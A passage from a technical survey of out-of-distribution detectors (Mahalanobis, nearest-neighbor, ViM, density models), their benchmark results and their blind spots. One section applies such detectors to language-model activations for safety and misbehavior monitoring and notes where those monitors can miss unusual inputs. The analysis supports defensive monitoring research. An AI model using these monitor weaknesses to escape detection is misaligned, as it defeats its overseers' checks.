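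| (3, 3) | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| (3, 30) | 900 | 900.9 | −0.9 |

The plain distance ranks the first two inputs as equally anomalous. The relative distance flags only (0, 0), which falls between the classes. The input (3, 3) is typical of its class in the direction that separates the classes, and its unusual value in the other direction cancels out. This cancellation helps when most directions carry only noise shared by normal and anomalous inputs. Ren and colleagues found this when they tested a CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-10 images, where the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81.

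In the last row, an input thirty standard deviations from anything in the training data gets the same score as (3, 3), because it is unusual only in the direction the classes share, which the subtraction cancels out. A horse with a horn could be such an input, if the network encodes the horn in a direction it doesn't use to tell its classes apart. So besides its assumptions about the normal data, relative distance assumes that anomalies stand out in directions that separate the known classes.

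### Distance to the nearest neighbors

A Gaussian can also misrepresent a class whose features surround an empty region. If the features form a ring, their mean lies in the empty middle, and an input at the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of zero. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) assume no particular shape in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They tested each class's features for normality, and the features failed the test.

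Their detector stores the feature vectors of the training images, each divided by its length. It does the same to a new image's features, computes the distance to every stored vector, and uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest as the score. With $k = 50$, their setting for CIFAR-10, an image counts as familiar if at least fifty training images lie close to it. One odd training image therefore can't make a whole region look normal. For vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1 separated by an angle $\theta$,

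$$\lVert u - v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

so the score depends only on the directions of the vectors. On ImageNet, leaving out the division by length made the miss rate about 61 percentage points worse. Sun and colleagues explain that normal images tend to have longer feature vectors, and long vectors can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions.

The method needs enough stored examples to cover the normal region, but a small fraction of the training set can be enough. With 1% of the ImageNet training images and $k$ reduced in proportion, the average miss rate was 39.2%, against 38.5% with all of them. The features matter more than the number of stored examples. When Sun and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a loss that pulls images of the same class together, the average miss rate fell from 29.2% to 11.1%.

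They also proved that the detector matches the best possible decision rule, given the estimated densities, under the strong assumption that anomalies are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense normal region. The detector assumes nothing about the shape of the normal data, but it still depends on anomalies lying away from that data.

### ViM: an extra logit for leftover features

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features with logits. Wang and colleagues assume that normal features lie close to a flat, low-dimensional subspace. To find it, they shift the origin of feature space so that the last layer's bias terms disappear, then keep the 1,000 directions in which the training features are largest (512 for networks with fewer features). The residual $r$ is the part of a new image's features that falls outside this subspace. A large residual means the network has produced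 a combination of features that training images rarely produce.

The length of the residual then becomes an additional logit:

$$z_0 = \alpha \lVert r \rVert$$

The constant $\alpha$ is set so that the virtual logit $z_0$ has the same average over the training images as the top logit. The softmax runs over the usual logits plus $z_0$, and the probability it assigns to $z_0$ is the anomaly score. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, $z_0$ supplies the missing eleventh output, "none of these". In an example with three classes, logits of 5, 1 and 1 and a virtual logit of 3 give an anomaly score of 0.12. Raising the virtual logit to 7 raises the score to 0.88.

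Ranking images by this probability is equivalent to ranking them by $\alpha\lVert r\rVert + E(x)$, where $E(x)$ is the energy score. An image can therefore score as anomalous because it resembles no class or because its features leave the usual subspace. The method misses an unfamiliar image if it has large logits and a small residual. Among four collections of unfamiliar images, the wildlife photographs of iNaturalist had the smallest average residual, at 4.65, and textures had the largest, at 8.16. On one of the main test networks, ViM beat every other method on textures but came third on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ranking to iNaturalist's small residuals.

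### Density models

A density model estimates how common each combination of features is in normal data and flags combinations with low density. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), from Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, fits one Gaussian to each class after training and adds them up:

$$q(f) = \sum_c q(f \mid c)\, q(c)$$

Here $q(c)$ is the share of training images in class $c$. Fitting takes one pass through the training set and needs no outlier examples. Unlike the detector of Lee and colleagues, DDU gives every class its own covariance, so classes can differ in how spread out they are.

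That flexibility requires more data. A network commonly used in these tests has 640 features, so its covariance matrix has more than 200,000 distinct entries. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class for estimating a separate matrix, while a shared covariance can use all 50,000. According to Müller and Hein, attempts to add such mixtures to existing ImageNet classifiers without retraining have not succeeded.

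Mukhoti and colleagues use feature density to detect novelty and the softmax to measure ambiguity. A badly written digit that could be a 4 or a 9 has an uncertain label, and collecting more data will not make it clearer, but it is still a normal digit. A detector based on low confidence may flag it as an anomaly. To test the distinction, they trained networks on a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits and used pictures of clothing as anomalies. The feature densities of the digits and the clothing were clearly separate in a ResNet-18 trained with an additional constraint, but overlapped in two older kinds of network without it.

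### Feature collapse

The overlap is a symptom of feature collapse, which *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes as a network mapping normal and anomalous inputs to the same place in feature space. For example, a network can perfectly separate points with a positive first coordinate from points with a negative one by using a single feature equal to that coordinate. But then (1, 50) gets the same feature as (1, 0), even if no training point had a second coordinate above 2. Every distance and density computed from that feature is therefore the same for both points, and so are the logits.

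Classification training does little to prevent collapse, because discarding information that doesn't help predict the labels doesn't increase the training loss. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) trained two small networks to the same accuracy of about 99% and concluded that accuracy alone cannot reveal collapse.

The usual remedy is a constraint during training that ties distances between features to distances between inputs:

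$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \leq \lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2)\rVert \leq K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

A function that satisfies both bounds is called bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound prevents different inputs from having the same features, and the upper bound prevents a trivial change in the input from changing the features much.

One way to encourage this is a gradient penalty, which increases the training loss whenever the network's sensitivity to its input is above or below a fixed value. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), which introduced the detector DUQ, found that penalizing deviations in only one direction did not help. The penalty also makes training difficult. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until spectral normalization replaced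 the penalty.

Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch its input. DDU combines it with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, so the layer computes $x + g(x)$. If $g$ changes by at most $c$ times the distance between two inputs, with $c$ below 1, the layer's outputs are between $1 - c$ and $1 + c$ times as far apart as the inputs. But this guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c = 0.5$, ten layers could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size. Reversible networks, which can reconstruct their input exactly, offer a firmer guarantee, but they use much more memory and can be difficult to train.

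Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested the constraint on two detectors that use a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, one detector had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint, no better than guessing, and 0.959 with it. The other detector's AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained versions also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers also proved that the training objective of these detectors encourages collapse, which makes them more prone to it than an ordinary classifier. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduce collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Training the network to also reconstruct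 its input did not prevent collapse.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that the lower bound requires a measure of distance between inputs, which is hard to choose for data with many dimensions. Moving a photograph of a dog a few pixels to the left may change more pixel values than replacing the dog's head with a wolf's. The bound also can't hold for every possible image. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and no continuous function can map them to 640 features without mapping some different images to the same point. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) argues that a network can still roughly preserve meaningful distances among realistic inputs after greatly reducing the number of dimensions. That may be enough for unfamiliar photographs, but it doesn't guarantee anything about inputs unlike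 those used to train or check the network.

### From image features to activations

The simplest way to adapt the method of Lee and colleagues to language models is to apply it to one that still sorts inputs into classes. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does this with a guardrail, a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. The detector averages the activations over a prompt's tokens, fits a mean for each class and one shared covariance, and flags prompts that are far from both means.

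A general-purpose language model has no such list of classes. One of the detectors in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) therefore measures the Mahalanobis distance to a single mean computed from safe examples. This assumes that all safe text, including poetry, code and French, forms one Gaussian cloud. If those kinds of text form separate clusters, the detector also counts the gaps between them as normal. The paper also tests a mixture of Gaussians, which allows for several clusters.

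Its Mahalanobis detector adds a constant $\lambda$ to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix, a standard way to keep the calculation stable. The constant also changes what the detector flags. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, the squared distance of (0, 1.5) was four times that of (3, 0). Adding 1 to each variance makes both squared distances 1.8.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how activations change from one layer to the next and divides each change by its standard deviation. Like the agent monitor in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, it ignores correlations at this step. Suppose two activations each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An input that raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1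 has a squared distance of 2 if the detector treats them separately, and 20 if it uses the full covariance. The simpler version needs far fewer examples to fit, but it can miss an unusual combination of individually ordinary values.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* justifies its scaling by claiming that misbehavior shows up most clearly in directions where normal processing varies little. Ren and colleagues found the reverse for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, where the useful differences were in the 120 directions with the most variance. Normal data alone cannot show which pattern a new anomaly will follow, so choosing how to weight the directions requires guessing what the anomalies will look like.

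## What the benchmarks show on distant and similar inputs

Researchers who introduce a detector usually choose their own networks, test sets and tuning methods, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues compared the test sets used in more than a hundred papers and found no consistent pattern. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, evaluates about 40 methods on the same tests.

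### OpenOOD v1.5

The benchmark's four collections of normal images are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the thousand-class ImageNet-1K, and a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. Both ImageNet collections have two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of the much larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-checked images. The far-OOD sets contain plant photographs from iNaturalist, pictures of textures, and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs.

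Zhang and colleagues removed about 2,500 images from the CIFAR test sets because they overlapped with the normal classes. They also left out two popular test sets whose resized images contain obvious artifacts. They chose each detector's settings on separate validation images from other classes to avoid tuning on the test data. The results below are AUROCs in percent. The ImageNet-1K classifier is a ResNet-50, and the CIFAR-10 classifier is a ResNet-18.

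| Detector | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Energy score | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.6 | 91.2 |
| ReAct | 77.4 | 93.7 | 87.1 | 90.4 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 | 75.3 | 78.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 | 74.3 | 84.2 | 89.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 86.4 | 89.8 | 92.2 |
| Nearest neighbor | 71.1 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 93.0 |
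| ViM | 72.1 | 92.7 | 88.7 | 93.5 |

On ImageNet-1K, ASH beats MSP, the 2016 baseline, by 10.5 points on far-OOD images but by only 2.2 points on near-OOD images. This closes 71% of the gap between MSP and a perfect score on far-OOD images, and 9% on near-OOD images. Nearest neighbor and ViM also beat MSP on far-OOD images but do worse than MSP on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near-OOD progress has been slower partly because researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data. The best near-OOD result in the benchmark was 82.2, from ASH on a classifier trained with AugMix, which mixes randomly altered versions of each training image.

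Some plainly abnormal images also get past detectors. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested detectors on simple synthetic images that look nothing like photographs, and many performed poorly. Müller and Hein later ran 17 such tests, counting a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images as normal. The ordinary Mahalanobis detector failed 10 tests on a SwinV2 network and 14 on a network based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Dividing the features by their length fixed all of these failures.

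### Rankings that change with the data and the network

ASH is the best detector in the table on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10, where it trails MSP by more than twelve points on both similar and distant inputs. Nearest neighbor has the highest near-OOD score on CIFAR-10 but scores five points below MSP on ImageNet-1K.

Mahalanobis distance varies even more. Its near-OOD AUROC is 84.2 on CIFAR-10, 58.7 on CIFAR-100 and 55.4 on ImageNet-1K, where it is barely better than guessing. Relative Mahalanobis distance reaches 77.0 with the same ImageNet-1K network, so the features contained much of the information needed, but the plain distance failed to use it. This fits Ren and colleagues' explanation that variation shared by normal and anomalous inputs can mask the useful differences.

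In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 54 kinds of plankton that matter for monitoring a bay in southern China. They used 26 less important kinds as near-OOD data, and bubbles, body fragments and other debris as one of two far-OOD groups. Yet another detector, ViM, did best of the 22 they tested, especially on far-OOD images. But they report each detector's result on whichever of several networks gave it the best score, and an operator could make that choice only with a labeled sample of the anomalies.

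How well a detector works depends heavily on the network. ASH and ReAct lead the ImageNet-1K table with a ResNet-50, but Zhang and colleagues found that both lose much of their advantage on vision transformers, while relative Mahalanobis distance improves. With Swin-T, a small transformer, *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 82.5 for MSP and 45.4 for ASH, which is worse than guessing.

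Müller and Hein compared the miss rates of detectors on 44 ImageNet models, again with each detector set to accept 95% of normal images. A detector that scored images at random would miss 95%. On average, ASH missed 90.7%, MSP 52.7%, and the length-normalized Mahalanobis detector 34.9%. But on a ResNet-50 trained to give images of the same class similar features, ASH had the lowest miss rate, at 40.6%, and the ordinary Mahalanobis detector missed 95.5%.

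An operator who knows what the anomalies will look like can test several detectors and keep the best. If the operator doesn't know, the benchmark rankings are a weak guide, because they may not hold for the operator's network and data.

### Harmless changes and real errors

In the standard tests, the normal images closely resemble the training images. Full-spectrum evaluation adds images that show known classes but look different from the training images. These include images with blur and other corruptions from ImageNet-C, drawings and other renditions from ImageNet-R, and newly collected photographs from ImageNet-V2. The detector should accept all of these and still flag new classes.

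Most detectors lose more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K when Zhang and colleagues add these images, and MSP falls from 76.0 to 60.8. MOS, which trains the classifier with its classes sorted into groups, drops the least, from 72.9 to 66.2. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still describes full-spectrum evaluation as challenging.

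But some of the extra alarms are useful. The ResNet-50 classifies 76.2% of the ordinary test images correctly, but only 54.4% of the full-spectrum ones. When a detector flags a distorted photograph of a dog, the classifier may have mislabeled it, so the alarm can help an operator who wants to find wrong answers rather than new classes.

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) examined the two goals separately. They first built a test set that differs from ImageNet-1K in its classes but little else. It has 31,807 images from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K, collected by the same process as the ImageNet-1K images. They spent 20 hours selecting classes that people can tell apart from those in ImageNet-1K. For example, they excluded violas because they are nearly indistinguishable from violins in photographs.

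They then used a separate network to measure each image's distance from its nearest neighbor in ImageNet-1K. At the same distance, newer detectors reacted more strongly to known objects in an unusual style than to new classes. In one case, zooming in on an ostrich lowered the classifier's probability for "ostrich" only from 1.00 to 0.98, but the photograph's familiarity ranking among the ImageNet-OOD images fell by 38.4% with ViM and 39.6% with ReAct.

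Across nine detectors and 13 network architectures, the newer methods were barely better than MSP at finding the new classes, and none beat it at catching the classifier's errors. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky attribute both results to normal images that the classifier gets wrong. MSP tends to give these images low scores, which counts as a false alarm in a test for new classes but as a success in a test for errors. The newer detectors had improved on earlier benchmarks mainly by accepting more of these misclassified images, rather than by catching more images of new classes, which makes them less useful to an operator who wants a warning when the classifier is wrong.

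### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced, adds examples of abnormal inputs to the classifier's training. The classifier learns to label normal images correctly and to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees an outlier. With $K$ classes, the loss for a normal image $x$ with label $y$ and an outlier $x'$ is

$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')$$

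where $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. With ten classes and $\lambda = 1$, an even spread costs 2.30. If the classifier instead gives one class a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, the outlier costs 4.15. After training, MSP should be low on the sample outliers and, with luck, on other unfamiliar inputs too.

How well outlier exposure works depends on which outliers the classifier saw in training. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues took training outliers from 597 ImageNet classes. None of these classes appear in the test sets, but the images resemble those in one of the two near-OOD sets. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised the near-OOD AUROC from 80.3 to 88.3, the best in the benchmark. Its far-OOD AUROC was 81.4, above MSP's 77.8 but below the 82.9 of relative Mahalanobis distance, which needs no outliers. On the 200-class version of ImageNet, with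 the other 800 classes as training outliers, the near-OOD AUROC rose from 83.3 to 84.8 and the far-OOD AUROC fell from 90.1 to 89.0.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports the same pattern. Outlier exposure was nearly perfect on some small benchmarks but did less well on larger ones. On the small benchmarks, the training outliers overlapped with the test outliers in feature space. The paper concludes that it is hard to find training outliers that cover the range of possible shifts when the normal data is large and varied.

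Tuning a finished detector on sample outliers, as Liang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues did, causes a similar problem. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much this tuning can inflate results. They fitted scoring rules to sample outliers that either were other images from the test collection or came only from different collections.

For a linear rule that used all the features, the change lowered the average AUROC from 98.9 to 91.7 on ImageNet-1K and from 94.5 to 74.7 on CIFAR-100. A comparison score that needed no outliers reached 89.1 on ImageNet-1K and 80.8 on CIFAR-100. Tuning on the wrong outliers therefore still helped somewhat on ImageNet-1K, but on CIFAR-100 it was worse than not tuning.

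The loss has a simple geometric cause. A linear rule fitted to one collection learns the direction in which that collection's average features differ from the normal average. Let $\Delta$ be this difference, measured in units of the data's own spread, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $\Delta$ and the average difference for the other collections. A rule fitted to those other collections separates the new one less well, by

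$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

If the averages are 3 standard deviations apart and the angle is 60 degrees, the separation falls from 3 to 1.5. For Gaussian scores with equal spread, that lowers the AUROC from 98 to 86.

Lee and Kang found that the angle depends on the rule's inputs. Some rules' inputs included which known classes an image was close to, so these rules could learn, for example, that the outliers in one collection tend to look like mushrooms. Their average cosine was 0.42 on ImageNet-1K. The average was 0.91 for rules that used the distances to the known classes but not which class each distance belonged to, and much more of their performance carried over. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection, as OpenOOD does, caused no measurable inflation.

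### Pretraining

Pretraining the classifier on a larger dataset can improve detection as much as replacing the detector. Müller and Hein's results for the ConvNeXtV2-L network show the effect of each change separately. When the network was trained only on ImageNet-1K, MSP missed 58.6% of the anomalous images in the OpenOOD test sets. Switching to the length-normalized Mahalanobis detector lowered this to 36.2%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K and keeping MSP lowered it to 35.0%, and making both changes lowered it to 18.8%.

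Pretraining without labels also helps. Zhang and colleagues added a simple classifier to DINOv2, an existing vision model trained on unlabeled images. On every near- and far-OOD test they compared, the combined model outperformed a network of the same size trained with ImageNet-1K labels.

In 2021, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan argued that fine-tuning all of a large pretrained transformer on the labeled normal data greatly improves near-OOD detection. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, revisited this claim with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They left the network unchanged and fitted a single Gaussian to the features of the normal images, ignoring the class labels. With the 200-class version of ImageNet as normal data, the average near-OOD AUROC rose from 70.7 with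 a small DINOv3 model to 79.7 with a medium one and 88.7 with a large one. A more elaborate detector, which measures how typical an input is of its local region of feature space, scored 9.3 points lower than the Gaussian on the small model and 0.5 points lower on the large one. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar data, the elaborate detector reached 94.3, close to the fine-tuned models.

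Networks pretrained with ImageNet-21K labels may already have learned about the classes that the tests treat as new. SSB-hard takes all its classes from ImageNet-21K, so such a network was probably trained to recognize them. Its last layer no longer has outputs for them, but its features may still represent them well.

This overlap cannot explain all of the gain. Only one of NINCO's 64 classes comes from ImageNet-21K, and more than half come from a collection meant to exclude ImageNet-21K's classes. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K still lowered the normalized Mahalanobis detector's miss rate on NINCO from 43.0% to 18.4% with ConvNeXtV2-L. ImageNet-21K may, however, have taught the network to distinguish similar plants and animals. The overlap is harder to assess for DINOv3 because its training collection has about 1.7 billion unlabeled images. The results show that pretraining helps detect classes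 missing from a classifier's labels, but they provide much less evidence about inputs that were also missing from pretraining.

### Contaminated test sets

An OOD test set can also contain in-distribution images by mistake. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K, ignoring unclear cases. They found objects from ImageNet-1K classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures, but in only 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from the iNaturalist plants.

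Some of the overlap comes from the choice of classes. For instance, Places has a hayfield class and ImageNet-1K has a hay class. In other cases, the picture happens to contain a known object, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

Contamination, where images labeled anomalous contain normal objects, penalizes good classifiers. In a photograph of a desert road, a vision transformer confidently recognized a pole, which is an ImageNet-1K class. The test treated the image as anomalous, so this counted as a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 did not recognize the pole, and its low-confidence answer counted as a correct detection. On one contaminated set, more than 85% of the images that a strong detector appeared to miss contained a normal object.

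Bitterwolf and colleagues made NINCO to avoid this problem. They researched each class and inspected every image themselves, removing any with a visible or possible ImageNet-1K object. On this cleaner set, near-OOD detection is still harder than far-OOD detection. With a ConvNeXtV2-B network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, Müller and Hein's normalized Mahalanobis detector missed 22.4% of NINCO images and 1.3% of the iNaturalist plant images.

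SSB-hard remains half of OpenOOD's near-OOD test for ImageNet. If a detector treated the 41.6% of its images that are contaminated with known objects like normal images, and perfectly separated the rest, its AUROC would be only 79. Low scores on SSB-hard therefore make detectors look worse than they are. A score well above 79 also needs explaining, because the detector must be flagging many images that contain a known object.

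### The gap in 2026

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong classifier whose pretraining data included ImageNet-21K. The table shows the best result for each test set.

| Test set | AUROC | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants (far) | 99.8 | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 98.8 | 5.8% |
| Textures (far) | 94.1 | 21.2% |
| NINCO (near) | 96.7 | 16.9% |
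| SSB-hard (near) | 92.7 | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k (new) | 84.2 | 65.0% |

On the OpenOOD sets, the average is 94.7 for near-OOD images and 97.6 for far-OOD images, a gap of about 3 points. The gap for the best near-OOD method in OpenOOD v1.5 is 14 points. These averages of 94.7 and 97.6 are somewhat optimistic because the best detector differs between test sets and nobody could pick it in advance. The 92.7 on SSB-hard is well above 79. Some of the known objects there may be minor background details that a detector can reasonably overlook, but the network has also seen ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard's classes.

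Other recent detectors still show a wide gap between distant and similar inputs. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses a model trained on images and text, reports AUROCs of 80.2 on SSB-hard and 84.2 on NINCO, compared with 96.7 on Textures.

Fi-ImageNet-1k, the new set in the table, contains 655 images from ImageNet-1K's own validation set that were mislabeled and fit none of the thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish originally labeled an electric ray. Annotators compared each image with similar ImageNet-1K classes and kept it only if they agreed on a specific class outside the list. The set is difficult by design, because people had already mistaken every image for a known class. The images went through the same collection process as the normal ones, so a detector can't rely on differences between data sources.

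Better networks help less on this set. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers, from a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters to a DINOv3 model with 6.7 billion. The best detector for the ResNet-50 missed 80.2% of the images, and the best for the DINOv3 model missed 64.4%.

The researchers also tested eight models that compare images with text. These models can score an image by its similarity to the names of the known classes, but detectors using the best of these scores missed 77.8% of the new images on average. Adding names of other classes lets the detector flag an image that matches one of them better than it matches the known classes. When a language model supplied about 19,600 names of classes similar to the known ones, the average miss rate fell to 58.6%. When the researchers supplied the true names of the 522 new classes, it fell to 13.8%, and the best model missed 6.0%. The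 models had therefore learned enough to separate most of the new images from the normal ones, but the detector needed the names of the new classes to do so.

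## Whether the detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier keep struggling with similar inputs because they measure the wrong quantity, and that a better scoring rule, a larger network or a cleaner benchmark will not fix this.

### The argument

Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart, so a network that sorts cars from trucks may never learn what distinguishes a dog from a truck. A confidence score computed from this network measures how uncertain it is about which known label to give, and a feature score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Neither score is the probability that the input comes from a different distribution. For example, the network can have low confidence on a training photograph that shows both a car and a truck, and high confidence on a photograph of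 a dog that it labels a truck, although only the dog photograph is out-of-distribution.

Bayes' rule gives the quantity that Li and colleagues say a detector should estimate:

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{(1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are anomalous, and $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{in}}$ are the densities of anomalous and normal inputs. Normal data provide information only about $p_{\text{in}}$. In one of their examples, normal and anomalous inputs are numbers drawn from bell curves centered at 0 and 2, respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 3 and −3 are equally rare among normal inputs, but 3 is about 55 times as common among anomalous inputs as among normal ones, while −3 is about 3,000 times as common among normal inputs as among anomalous ones. Zhang and Wischik also argue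 in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that a ratio of densities is the principled score.

This part of the argument applies to any detector fitted only to normal data, whether or not it uses a classifier. Flagging whatever is rare amounts to assuming that anomalies are equally likely everywhere, as Sun and colleagues openly assumed in their proof about nearest neighbors. Nobody can compute the right answer without knowing something about the anomalies, so a detector built without that knowledge has to use a substitute, and it is slightly unfair to criticize it for answering the wrong question. The experiments by Li and colleagues are useful because they measure how much the substitutes reduce detection performance.

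### Features that overlap

In the simplest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplane, cat and truck. The network classified 95% of the test images correctly. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because training had not required the network to tell the two animals apart. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

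A three-class network is easy to fault, so Li and colleagues also examined four ImageNet classifiers. For each one, they trained a linear classifier on its features to tell normal images from anomalous ones, then tested it on images it had not seen. They call this linear classifier an oracle because it learns from examples of the anomalies, which a real detector would not have. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate normal images from the hardest anomalous ones, such as those in ImageNet-OOD. They describe its remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses those features.

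The oracle's error is an estimate of how much information the features lack, so "irreducible" is too strong. The oracle can only draw a flat boundary, and many detectors are not limited to one. If normal inputs lay around 0 and anomalous ones around both 5 and −5, a linear score would have an AUROC of about 0.5, while squared distance from 0 would separate the groups almost perfectly. The estimate is probably fair for these networks, because the best of six real detectors consistently scored below the oracle on ImageNet-OOD.

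### Features that do not matter

Even when the features contain the difference, it may lie in a few directions among hundreds, and the other directions add noise to the distance. Suppose anomalous inputs differ from normal ones only by a shift of 4 standard deviations in one of $d$ independent directions. A detector that measured the squared distance in that direction alone would have an AUROC of 0.995.

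Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations in all $d$ directions. For normal inputs, this sum has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. The shift adds 16 to the mean, however many directions there are. If both groups' sums are roughly bell-shaped, then

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{16}{\sqrt{4d + 64}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The $4d$ combines the variances of the two groups, $2d$ each, and the 64 is the extra variance that the shift gives the anomalous group.

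| Directions | Added by the shift | Spread of normal scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 4.5 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 44.7 | 0.60 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 90.5 | 0.55 |

Many mid-sized language models have 4,096 activations per token at each layer. With that many independent directions, the shift would have to be about 14 standard deviations to bring the AUROC back to 0.94. Anyone who knows which direction to check can still detect the anomaly as easily as before.

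To measure this effect in real networks, Li and colleagues used the anomalous images to choose the directions. They found the directions in which the normal and anomalous features together varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle.

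However, the best directions differed for each kind of anomaly. With a small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it much worse on textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to find the useful directions from normal data alone, but on the vision transformers they performed about the same as or worse than ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

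Li and colleagues also changed the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features step by step until it treated every direction alike, which turns Mahalanobis distance into ordinary distance. The fit to the normal data got worse, yet detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. This can happen when anomalies differ from normal data in directions where normal data vary a lot. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and 999 others have a variance of 1. A shift of 4 standard deviations in the wide direction adds 1,600 to the ordinary squared distance, which has a standard deviation of about 148, but only 16 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which has a standard deviation of about 45. The same shift in a narrow direction adds 16 to both, so Mahalanobis distance detects it better because its standard deviation is smaller.

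Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in networks that classify documents and newsgroup posts, and presents the work as complementary to Li and colleagues'. Its detector uses 77 measurements of how a network's internal representation of an input changes when parts of the network are switched off. For four document classes the network had never seen, a Mahalanobis detector fitted to these measurements had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.91, while a linear classifier trained on the same measurements with labeled anomalies reached 0.96 to 0.99. In the worst case, a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the labeled classifier reached 0.88 and every detector without labels scored between 0.51 and 0.60. The loss in performance from working without labels therefore ranges from modest to nearly total, and its size cannot be predicted from normal data alone.

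A faulty test can produce the same gap. Balachandran's detector at first scored 0.326 on office memos, far worse than guessing, while the labeled classifier was perfect. The network had been trained on memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the detector scored 0.911.

### Confidence about the wrong thing

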